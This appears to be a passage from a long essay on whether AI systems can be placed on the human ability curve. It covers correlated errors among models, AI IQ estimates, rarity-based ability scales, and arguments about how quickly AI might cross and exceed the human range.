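This variation can blur neighbouring spikes together, especially when leading models are only a few points apart. There is still little reason to expect a bell curve overall, because a single choice of effort setting or software can change a copy's performance a lot, and millions of copies may share the same default.

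### A thousand copies and a thousand people

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 60% of questions every copy is right, on 20% every copy is wrong in the same way, and on the remaining 20% each copy independently has a 60% chance of being right. One copy then gets 72% of the questions right. A majority vote of a thousand copies gets 80%, because voting corrects the independent errors but not the shared ones. If a thousand people each had an independent 72% chance of being right on every question, their majority would almost never be wrong.

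Even models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for developer and design, so models may be making more similar errors as they improve.

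*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement in a newer test. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation r, they are worth only this many independent votes:

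n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The nine models in Kohli's panel came from seven developers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A thousand voters with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.6, and adding more would barely help, because the total approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce a thousand votes to 91. Errors are probably more correlated among copies of a single model than among models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand copies would be equivalent to 1.25 independent votes.

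*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related limit for yes-or-no questions. Each model has an error rate e, and ρ measures how strongly a shared hidden influence drives their errors, from 0 to 1. As the number of models grows, the majority's error rate approaches:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(e) is the point on the normal curve with a share e of the area to its left. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the majority will be wrong 23% of the time, even with an unlimited number of models. If ρ is 0.1, the figure is 5%.

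Real people aren't fully independent either, since they read the same books and find the same questions hard. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the questions. By the same formula, a thousand such people would be equivalent to between 6 and 12, compared with about 3 for a thousand models as correlated as those in the panel. This comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli defines the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human judges, so an error that most people share isn't counted.

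Shared errors can do harm outside tests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been completely random. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom independent human recruiters would also have rejected. But when models share errors, a good candidate whom one model underrates is more likely to be underrated by the others too.

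A thousand copies can still do the work of a thousand workers if the job divides into a thousand separate parts. Different attempts also help when someone can recognise a correct answer, as when a computer program can be tested. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, although the majority vote couldn't show which one. Copies of a single model would give less varied answers to choose from.

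## Can an AI system be placed on the human curve?

Three OpenAI models received an IQ of 136 in 2026, each by a different method. GPT-5.3 scored 136 on an online test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. GPT-5.5 got the same figure from a website that converts benchmark results into IQs, and GPT-5.6 got it on a test whose owner keeps it off the internet. An IQ of 136 ranks a person in about the top 1 in 120.

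Psychologists find a person's rank by comparing their score with those of a norm sample of people the same age. No AI model belongs to such a sample, so an IQ of 136 for a model can mean at most that it did as well on one test as a person with that IQ would. A person's IQ also helps predict their other abilities. Someone who is good at puzzles will probably also learn quickly and follow complicated instructions, because these abilities correlate among people. An IQ is informative about a machine only if similar predictions hold for it.

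### The same puzzles in words and pictures

The website TrackingAI gives AI models the public Mensa Norway test, which has 35 visual puzzles. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), models that can process images get the original pictures, and the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times, and the latest answer counts.

Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, a Turkish newspaper article, lists all 26 results from April 2026. They range from 73 to 145. Twelve lie between 127 and 145, the other 14 between 73 and 115, and none in the gap. But only 18 models produced these results, because eight took the test in both formats:

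| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| GPT 5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |

Scores from pictures and scores from written descriptions differ by 27 points on average, almost two human standard deviations. GPT 5.4 Pro tied for first place when given the pictures and came last when given the descriptions. On the human curve, its two scores fall in the top 0.14% and the bottom 4%.

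Six of the eight models did better when the puzzles were described in words, probably because the person who wrote the description had already identified what was in the images. This can't explain GPT 5.4 Pro's score of 73. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that a model with 73 on the public test scored 130 on TrackingAI's unpublished one, though the article calls it GPT 5.5 Pro in one place and GPT 5.4 Pro in another. If the model is GPT 5.4 Pro, its 73 seems more likely to come from a fault in the testing than from an inability to solve puzzles.

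Small differences at the top also mean little. Even if the 35 puzzles covered only the 72 points between the lowest and highest results, each would be worth about 2 points, so one or two puzzles could separate 145 from 141. Progress from year to year is clearer. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) reports a best score of 135 in 2025, the same year OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 63 with pictures.

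TrackingAI also has an unpublished test, which is less likely to have been in models' training data. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports the July 2026 results. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, scored 136 with or without pictures. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, while Claude Opus 4.8 and a third version of GPT-5.6, Luna Max, scored between about 117 and 123. Several identical scores may mean that the models failed the same few hard puzzles, in which case the test can't show which is better.

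### Turning benchmarks into IQs

In May 2026 the engineer and investor Ryan Shea had a website, AI IQ, that estimated IQs for more than 50 models without giving them an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes the method. Shea sorts 12 benchmarks into four groups, for abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. The abstract group consists of two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, and the academic group includes Humanity's Last Exam. A curve for each benchmark converts its score into an IQ, and the final figure is a plain average:

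IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) / 4

Shea draws the curves by hand. The maximum IQ a model can get from a benchmark is lower if the benchmark is easy or models may have seen its questions. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups to get an estimate, and missing results lower that estimate. GPT-5.5 had the highest estimate, at about 136. Claude Opus 4.7 had 132, and several leading Chinese models had between 112 and 118.

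The hand-drawn curves are the weak point, because converting scores to IQs requires knowing how many people reach each score, and nobody has given these 12 benchmarks to a representative sample of the population. Most people would probably get almost nothing right on the hardest ones, so their scores would not distinguish an IQ of 100 from an IQ of 120. VentureBeat notes that Shea shows the shape of each curve but has not published the data and exact formulas used to draw it.

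AI IQ's scores have little in common with human IQs. For example, it puts GPT-4-turbo, from October 2023, at about 75, which would be in the bottom 5% of people. But GPT-4-turbo could write working computer programs and translate between many languages, and hardly anyone with an IQ of 75 can do either.

Averaging the four group scores causes a smaller problem. If people's scores in the four groups correlated at 0.6, their averages would have an SD of about 12.5 instead of 15, since few people are equally good at everything. Someone who scored 136 in all four groups would then be rarer than an IQ of 136 implies and should get an overall IQ of 143. Publishers of human tests correct for this.

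AI IQ plots models on the human bell curve, with the best ones crowded into the right tail. The curve comes from the definition of IQ and does not show how the models are distributed.

Critics of the website mostly objected to the single number. One pointed out that GPT-5.5 had nearly mastered MMLU-Pro but failed half of ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. VentureBeat accepts much of the criticism but thinks companies need a common scale when choosing a model. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a ranking doesn't need to use units from human psychology.

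Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* instead converts the share of people who reach a given result into an IQ. About 7,000 of the 4.1 million Americans born in a given year, or 1 in 600, qualify for the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. That corresponds to an IQ of 144. About one American in 8 million gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to 177. Because AI systems got perfect scores under official grading in July 2026, the article gives them a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

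These counts are real, but they include only people who trained and entered. If ten times as many people could have got a perfect score with the same training, the IQ figure would fall by only 6 points, to 171, because the normal curve falls so steeply that far above the mean. The figure expresses how rare one mathematical achievement is and can't be used to infer other abilities.

### Why norms made for people can fail

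A norm applies only to test-takers who resemble the norm sample and take the test under the same conditions. AI models differ from people in several relevant ways.

The Mensa Norway puzzles are public, so descriptions of them and their answers could be in the models' training data. In April, nine of the 26 results on the public test were above 130, but on the unpublished test no model passed 130 until GPT-5.6 did in July. Memorization could account for some of that difference, but the unpublished test may also be harder.

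The same question can also measure different things in people and machines. Vocabulary is a good test for people because everyone hears many words, and those who learn more easily remember more of them. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a psychologist reports that an early version of ChatGPT did extremely well on vocabulary and got the highest possible marks for general information. A system trained on a huge amount of online text would probably do well on both, even if it couldn't learn a new word quickly.

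Even test conditions are hard to match between people and models. Everyone in a norm sample takes the test under the same rules, but a model's result can depend on the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of that test's levels, but human testing has no rule for deciding which software set-up makes the comparison fair.

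Models also have uneven profiles. Designers of human tests can arrange questions from easy to hard because someone who solves the hard ones can nearly always solve the easy ones, but that does not hold for AI. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, even when the wording changes slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). The best models solved almost every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 tested got through all the repetitions without a mistake (Techkoll, 2026, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test*).

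Researchers who use human test batteries find unevenness too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts such tests to measure ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, and calls the resulting profile of AI systems "jagged". In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) compare successive models with human norms and find that abilities have not advanced together. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi informally describes similar unevenness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted.

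An uneven profile is compatible with the finding that a single factor explains more of the variation among AI models than among people. That factor describes how models differ from one another, not how they differ from people. Suppose every model were about 3 SDs above the human average in mathematics and about 3 SDs below it in reading clocks, with better models slightly ahead in both. One number would then rank the models perfectly, but no single position on the human curve would describe any model's ability in both tasks.

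Leading models' abilities often differ only modestly between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on versions of the ECI restricted to one field. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

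### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think it is a mistake to look for an AI system's position on the human curve. They reject what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being on one scale, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others.

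They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general if it works for more kinds of goals and environments. They argue that there are countless kinds of both, and no neutral way to divide them up or decide how much each should count. Equally plausible formulas for combining them into a single score can therefore give very different results.

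Whether an AI system ranks above a person can depend on how much each ability counts, and no fact about either of them determines which weights are right. For example, a person might score 100 in both reasoning and perception, while an AI system scores 150 in reasoning and 60 in perception. If the two abilities count equally, the system is ahead by 105 to 100. If perception counts three times as much as reasoning, the person is ahead by 100 to 82.5.

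Human abilities are easier to sum up because they correlate, so weighting them differently gives similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "familiar" intelligence, and they call AI "strange" because its abilities combine in ways that people's rarely do. In their view, an IQ test at best measures something that correlates with broader abilities in humans. A high IQ score therefore does not show that a model has those broader abilities.

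The argument also works against people who dismiss AI because of its absurd mistakes. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who are fooled by optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. One such mistake might put an upper limit on a system's intelligence if intelligence were a single quantity, but if it has many dimensions, the mistake is evidence about only one or a few of them.

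This objection to AI IQs seems right, but it does not rule out every ranking. If one model is better than another at everything, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Successive models from the same company often come close to this. Weights can also be chosen for a purpose. An employer who needs legal research done can weight tasks by how much time they take, and the resulting ranking will be meaningful for that employer. The objection applies most strongly to general comparisons between a machine and a person, where ability profiles differ most and no particular purpose determines the weights.

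### Counting how many people could do it

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, keep people as the standard of comparison but give up the single number. They use 18 separate scales for kinds of ability and knowledge, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) set out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. The level of a task on each scale should depend on how many people in the whole world could do it:

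L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of humanity that succeeds and B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, one person in ten can do a task at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. Like an IQ, the level expresses rarity, but it does not assume a normal curve.

Romero and colleagues offer an analogy to defend using people as a measure for AI systems. We could measure tables using the average human foot as the unit of length, and the arbitrary choice of unit would not make the measurements arbitrary. They argue that comparisons with "human level" go wrong when the humans are a handful of students or online workers.

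To find p, they collected questions from international school tests and several reasoning tests, for which the share of correct answers in some group is known. They gave a language model the question, a description of the group and the group's result, and asked it to estimate the result for the world population, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language. They also used a language model to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5.

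If the original scales were right, one level would always make a task ten times as rare. In fact the estimates of B varied enormously:

| Ability | B | People expected to succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much material a task involves) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
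| Comprehension | about 1 | nearly everyone |

A model at level 3 in both attention and knowledge would thus be far more exceptional in attention, though it would look equally strong in both without this correction. After making the correction, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

The estimates are shaky. To check the method, the researchers had language models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at only 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the true results at about 0.83, so the language models apparently made the estimates worse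 for that test. Extrapolating to the whole world is also a much bigger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to the sample it came from.

Multiple-choice questions may also lower B. With four options, a quarter of people will be right by guessing, so p can't fall much below 0.25 however hard the question is. That may partly explain why comprehension has a base near 1, which would make the scale useless because every level would be equally common.

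The proposal nevertheless avoids much of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's criticism, because it gives a profile of abilities and doesn't require weighting them. But it can't measure anything beyond the best person alive. With a base of 10, a task that only one person in 8 billion can do is at level 9.9. If nobody can do a task, p is zero and the formula gives infinity, so comparing two superhuman systems requires extending the scale.

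### Two ways to go beyond the best human

Ryan Greenblatt proposes two such extensions in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from an AI safety research group. Greenblatt wanted to know what progress in effective compute would mean once AI systems match top researchers. The guess is that each tenfold gain could provide three times as many copies, make them 1.25 times as fast, and also make them better. The essay measures "better" in two ways:

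- **By rank.** Each tenfold gain improves a system's rank in a profession about 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th best.
- **By SD.** Each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 SDs of the ability found in that profession, which Greenblatt assumes is normally distributed.

Greenblatt extends the ranking beyond the best person on Earth by imagining many copies of the Earth and picking the best person from all of them. The table shows what each SD means in a profession with 2 million members.

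| SDs above the median | Share at least this good | Position in the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 317,000th |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 45,500th |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 63rd |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | best of 2 Earths |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | best of 390,000 Earths |
| 9 | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸ | best of 4 trillion Earths |
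| 11 | 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ | best of 3 × 10²¹ Earths |

The two rules agree for a system that moves from about 1.5 to 2.7 SDs above the median, where a 20-fold gain in rank and 1.2 SDs are the same thing. Higher up, people become rarer so quickly that a 20-fold gain in rank is worth less and less. It is worth about 0.55 SDs at 5 SDs above the median, and only 0.3 at 10. A system that starts in 2,700th place would progress as follows:

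| Tenfold gains | 20-fold rank rule | 1.2 SD rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700th | 2,700th |
| 1 | 135th | 27th |
| 2 | 7th | best of 15 Earths |
| 3 | best of 3 Earths | best of 24,000 Earths |
| 4 | best of 59 Earths | best of 160 million Earths |
| 5 | best of 1,200 Earths | best of 4 trillion Earths |
| 6 | best of 24,000 Earths | best of 5 × 10¹⁷ Earths |

In Greenblatt's example, AI systems start slightly below the best human researchers, and their effective compute then grows a millionfold, which is his median guess for the first year after AI takes over AI research. By the rank rule, they end up in most fields as good as the best researcher from a million Earths, or about 7 SDs above the median. By the SD rule, they end up about 11 SDs above it.

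The figure of 1.2 SDs comes partly from exams with known human results. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, effective compute grew perhaps 10- to 30-fold, and scores rose by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 in AP calculus. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about 1 SD each on programming and mathematics contests. Greenblatt stresses that the error bars are huge.

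Greenblatt prefers the SD rule overall, but suspects that it is too fast near the top of the human range and that the rank rule is too slow beyond it. The main example is Go. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program anyone could build now would be perhaps three to eight tenfold gains past the point where programs first beat the best human, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank rule, three gains would match the best player from 8,000 Earths, and eight would match the best from 26 billion. So the example counts against the rank rule only if the number of gains is below about seven.

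Greenblatt expects human variation to stop at around 7 to 9 SDs because of the physical limits of the brain, so more Earths would not keep producing better researchers. Neither rule should therefore be taken as a claim about real people, and 11 SDs refers only to an imagined continuation of whatever makes some researchers better than others. Being that far ahead might bring little benefit in fields with steeply diminishing returns.

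### Is ability in a profession normally distributed?

Greenblatt's SD rule assumes a normal distribution within each profession, and the essay does not test this. There are two reasons to doubt it.

Suppose a profession accepted only people with IQs above 130 and nothing else affected how good they were. Its IQ distribution would be lopsided, with an SD of about 5 points instead of 15. A gain of 1.2 SDs in the general population, or 18 points, would then equal about 3.5 of the profession's SDs. Greenblatt admits to mixing SDs from different populations but doubts that it matters much compared with the other uncertainties. With selection this strict, it would matter a great deal, but real professions select less strictly and for many qualities, so the true effect should be smaller.

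O'Boyle and Aguinis counted researchers' publications and found that output is also far from normally distributed. A few people produce so much more than the rest that a standard deviation of output would be a poor unit. Taking logarithms would solve this if output is lognormal, but not if it follows a power law.

The choice between Greenblatt's two rules resembles the dispute about those two curves. Suppose each tenfold gain in effective compute multiplies a system's research output by a fixed amount. If human output is lognormal, each gain raises the system by the same number of SDs on the logarithmic scale, as in the SD rule. If human output follows a power law, each gain improves the system's rank by the same factor, as in the rank rule. Nobody has settled which curve fits researchers' output better, so there is little basis for choosing one rule over the other.

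The rank rule looks more cautious but could imply greater productivity. If each SD doubles output, six tenfold gains under the SD rule multiply it by about 150. If output follows a power law in which the share of people above x is 1/x^1.5, six gains under the rank rule multiply it by 160,000. These curves are only illustrations, but they show that we can't determine how much work a superhuman system would do from a number of SDs or Earths alone.

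Greenblatt also describes a forecasting method that relies less on the shape of the human curve. Forecasters would measure how long AI systems take to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, then assume that progress continues at a similar rate. If that step took two years and the systems made five years' worth of progress in the following year, they would advance another 2.5 steps of the same size. Greenblatt puts the median employee at 1.5 SDs and the best few researchers at 4.5 in the wider field, so 2.5 steps would be 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 that the SD rule gives for six tenfold gains. Forecasters could equally well use a direct measure, such as how much a researcher improves an algorithm with a fixed amount of computing power, and they would then not need human SDs.

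## Does the narrow spread of human ability mean that AI will pass through it quickly?

Greenblatt's last method depends on how long AI systems take to get from an ordinary researcher's level to that of the best. Differences between people tell us little about how hard it is to build better machines, so the well-known argument that AI will need hardly any time because human brains are so much alike is invalid. AI has nonetheless begun to cross parts of the human range in months, for other reasons.

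### From the village idiot to Einstein

The argument goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. People tend to picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the last two side by side. In full, the argument runs:

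1. All human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by small genetic adjustments.
2. The gap between them is therefore tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees.
3. AI developers will move along the line at a fairly steady pace.
4. AI will therefore spend very little time between the village idiot and Einstein.

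The essay argues that the gap is small but doesn't explicitly say how long AI will take to cross it. Others concluded that AI would cross it quickly. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, a LessWrong post, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. It might then match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day. If so, people would have almost no experience with AI of ordinary human ability before they had to deal with something far more capable.

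Yudkowsky's line has no units. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Either placement can be reasonable, because Einstein's brain differed very little from other people's but his achievements differed enormously. The argument works only if there is a scale on which the human range is narrow and AI also progresses steadily, and the similarity of human brain design doesn't give us one.

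### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, accepts that human brains are nearly alike but denies that AI is therefore likely to pass through the human range quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same but have very different top speeds. The slow car in the yard is a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to mend. An inventor building a first car from scratch might look at the yard and conclude that a car able to do 2 miles per hour will soon reach rocket speeds, but getting from the first motor cars to a rocket car takes about two centuries of engineering.

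A slow human mind may be a damaged example of a very good design. If so, the balance between mutation and selection would produce a range of abilities whether the design was easy or hard to improve, so we can't infer from the range how hard improvement is. Grace allows one exception, which is if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the effort of designing a slightly better brain.

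Strictly harmful mutations probably explain only part of the variation in human intelligence, because many of the genetic variants that affect it are common. Grace's argument still holds, since common variants also adjust a design that already works, and nobody building an AI system starts with that design.

One reader of Grace's post suggested that computers might quickly become better examples of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best that people know how to make, and it would be strange to have a good design but only broken copies of it. That answer looks weaker now that OpenAI's adapter has raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by up to 80 points without changing the model's parameters. Some steps across the human range may therefore be quick repairs to an existing design, but we can't infer how many from the spread of human ability.

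Another reader argued from evolution that selection for intelligence among mammals was perhaps never very strong, so the whole distance from early mammals to people may be short in terms of design. The reader would not have been surprised if the best of 10,000 chimpanzees could match a person with an IQ of 70 on a test of abstract patterns. Grace agreed that weak selection would imply a short distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human, because that distance comes from improvements to the design rather than from damage. This seems a better reason to expect AI to pass through the human range quickly than the fact that human brains are similar, but neither of them could say how strong the selection had been.

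### How wide is the human range?

The range of human ability looks wide when measured by what people can do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both examples compare people already in the field, who are mostly above average. In running, the fastest people cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, even though their bodies have nearly the same design.

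This evidence counts against the idea that similar designs must perform similarly. It is weaker evidence about underlying ability, because small advantages can multiply, as they do in publishing papers. AI Impacts itself warns that learning and motivation may explain some of the gaps.

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* gives learning a larger role. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen would easily beat the post's author, but Carlsen has played for hours a day since the age of five, and people who practise equally would differ much less. On this view, people vary widely in competence but little in their ability to learn, and most of the remaining differences come from "broken parts", as in Grace's account. A program can match human competence without learning as efficiently as humans do. The Go champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games, while AlphaGo, a program from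 the AI company DeepMind, needed about 100 million to reach his level, or 2,000 times as many.

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing but could not square it with Grace's finding that game programs took decades to cross the human range. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* goes through several explanations and finds a difficulty with each:

- **Harmful mutations.** They explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.
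- **Unsuitable hardware.** Playing chess with a human brain may be like building a calculator out of blocks inside a computer game, so that poor players use almost none of their brain's power. But brains are well suited to driving, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.
- **Uneven abilities.** A machine may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others. It would still be surprising for the average to fall within the human range so often.
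- **A huge human range.** People may be so far beyond other animals that even the differences among them are large.

Alexander illustrates the last idea with a "zoological IQ" of 10 for a mouse, 20 for a chimpanzee, 50 for the village idiot, 100 for an average person and 200 for Einstein. An AI project that reached 20 in five years and continued at the same rate would take another 45 years to reach 200. But the result depends on the scale. If the project doubled its score at regular intervals, the step from village idiot to Einstein would take only twice as long as the step from mouse to chimpanzee.

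A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out a selection effect that may explain much of the puzzle. People hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds a contest in adding up spreadsheets, where computers far surpassed people long ago, so the well-known cases are biased towards slow crossings of the human range.

### Why do such similar brains perform so differently?

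The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached the same problem from the other direction in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*. If brains obeyed a scaling law with an exponent of 0.3, a person with 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual number of neurons (3 SDs above the mean) would have only 8% to 11% less of the error that depends on size. Yet a person 3 SDs above the mean in IQ can do things that most people can't, and a person 3 SDs below has trouble with simple reasoning. Millidge considers four solutions.

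The first is that a small reduction in error makes many more tasks possible, as when a 40-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. If most useful tasks are like this, scaling laws for error greatly understate what larger models will be able to do.

Millidge also considers whether the differences between people are tiny and only look large to us, partly because IQ tests leave out tasks that nearly everyone or nobody can do. This idea is close to Yudkowsky's view. Millidge thinks it is only part of the answer, because the ability to invent new technology matters on any scale.

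Another possible explanation is that differences in human ability have little to do with brain size and come from harmful mutations, which perhaps make the brain's signals noisier. Noise would disrupt a long chain of reasoning much more than recognising an object at a glance. It would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, since a noisy brain has to collect signals for longer to be sure of what it sees. If so, a brain without such mutations would be far more capable than any that exists. Forecasters who use the size of the brain to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI may be estimating what it takes to match that brain, and AI could reach ordinary human ability sooner than they predict.

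Finally, some people's brains may have a better architecture, which gets more out of each neuron. Millidge doubts this, because such differences should be visible in brain scans and should sort people into a few distinct types. A commenter suggested that brains might instead differ in small settings, like the learning rate that controls how fast an AI model's parameters change. Millidge agreed that these could vary smoothly and would explain a continuous range of IQs better than architecture does.

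Millidge favours an explanation that combines harmful mutations with large effects from small differences in error. If small reductions in error make many tasks possible, a modest increase in compute could carry AI across much of the human range. But if mutations cause most of the differences between people, we can't infer anything from those differences about what more compute will do, as Grace argued.

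Particular talents are also hard to explain by mutations. In the follow-up *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025), Millidge notes that some people program well but are poor at mathematics or writing, whereas thousands of small defects scattered randomly across the brain should make a person slightly worse at everything. Practice could magnify small initial differences, because children spend more time on what they learn quickly, but Millidge doubts that this is the whole explanation and has no settled answer. If talents are this specific, the width of the human range will vary by skill, and so will the time AI needs to cross it.

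### From neurons to compute

In July 2025, tickybob tried to express the range of human ability as an amount of training compute. Tickybob started from the finding that brain volume accounts for 5% to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores, then calculated how much neuron counts would have to vary if they accounted for all of the variance.

1. If volume explains 5% of the variance, its correlation with scores is √0.05, or 0.22. The spread in neuron counts would have to be 1/0.22, or 4.47, times as large to produce all the variation by itself.
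2. The largest estimate of the actual SD is 17% of the mean, and 4.47 × 17% is 76%.
3. The most intelligent of 10 billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above the mean, so this person would have 1 + 6.5 × 0.76, or about 6, times the average number of "effective neurons".
4. For a language model, six times the parameters call for about 36 times the compute, because developers increase the training data in proportion.

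The gap between a median person and a world-historical genius would then be about a 36-fold increase in compute, slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 36-fold increase would take 2.2 years. tickybob calls this a toy model and concludes that AI would need at most a few years to get from human level to superintelligence.

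The choice of measurements matters less than one might expect. If volume explains 15% of the variance and the SD of neuron counts is 10%, the genius has 2.7 times the average number of effective neurons, which is equivalent to 7 times the compute. An increase of that size would take 1.2 years instead of 2.2.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters much more. On a normal curve with an SD of 76%, anyone far below the median, including the village idiot, would have a negative number of neurons, which is impossible. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and SD avoids this. On that curve, someone 6.5 SDs above the middle has about 80 times the median number of effective neurons. By the same rule, that corresponds to 6,500 times the compute, or 5.5 years of growth.

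The conversion to compute is also doubtful. The factor of 36 assumes that a language model with six times the parameters also gets six times the data, but a genius does not have six times as much experience as an average person. Without the extra data, the factor falls to 6, which is little more than a year's growth in compute.

The weakest step is treating every difference between people as a difference in brain size. One commenter pointed out that a language model has the same number of parameters before and after training, although its ability rises from nothing to a high level. People may also differ mainly in how their neurons connect. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence, or 9% of the variance, but warns of many possible confounders, such as childhood nutrition. If good nutrition increases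 both brain size and test scores, the correlation overstates the effect of extra neurons, and the range in compute is wider than tickybob's figure.

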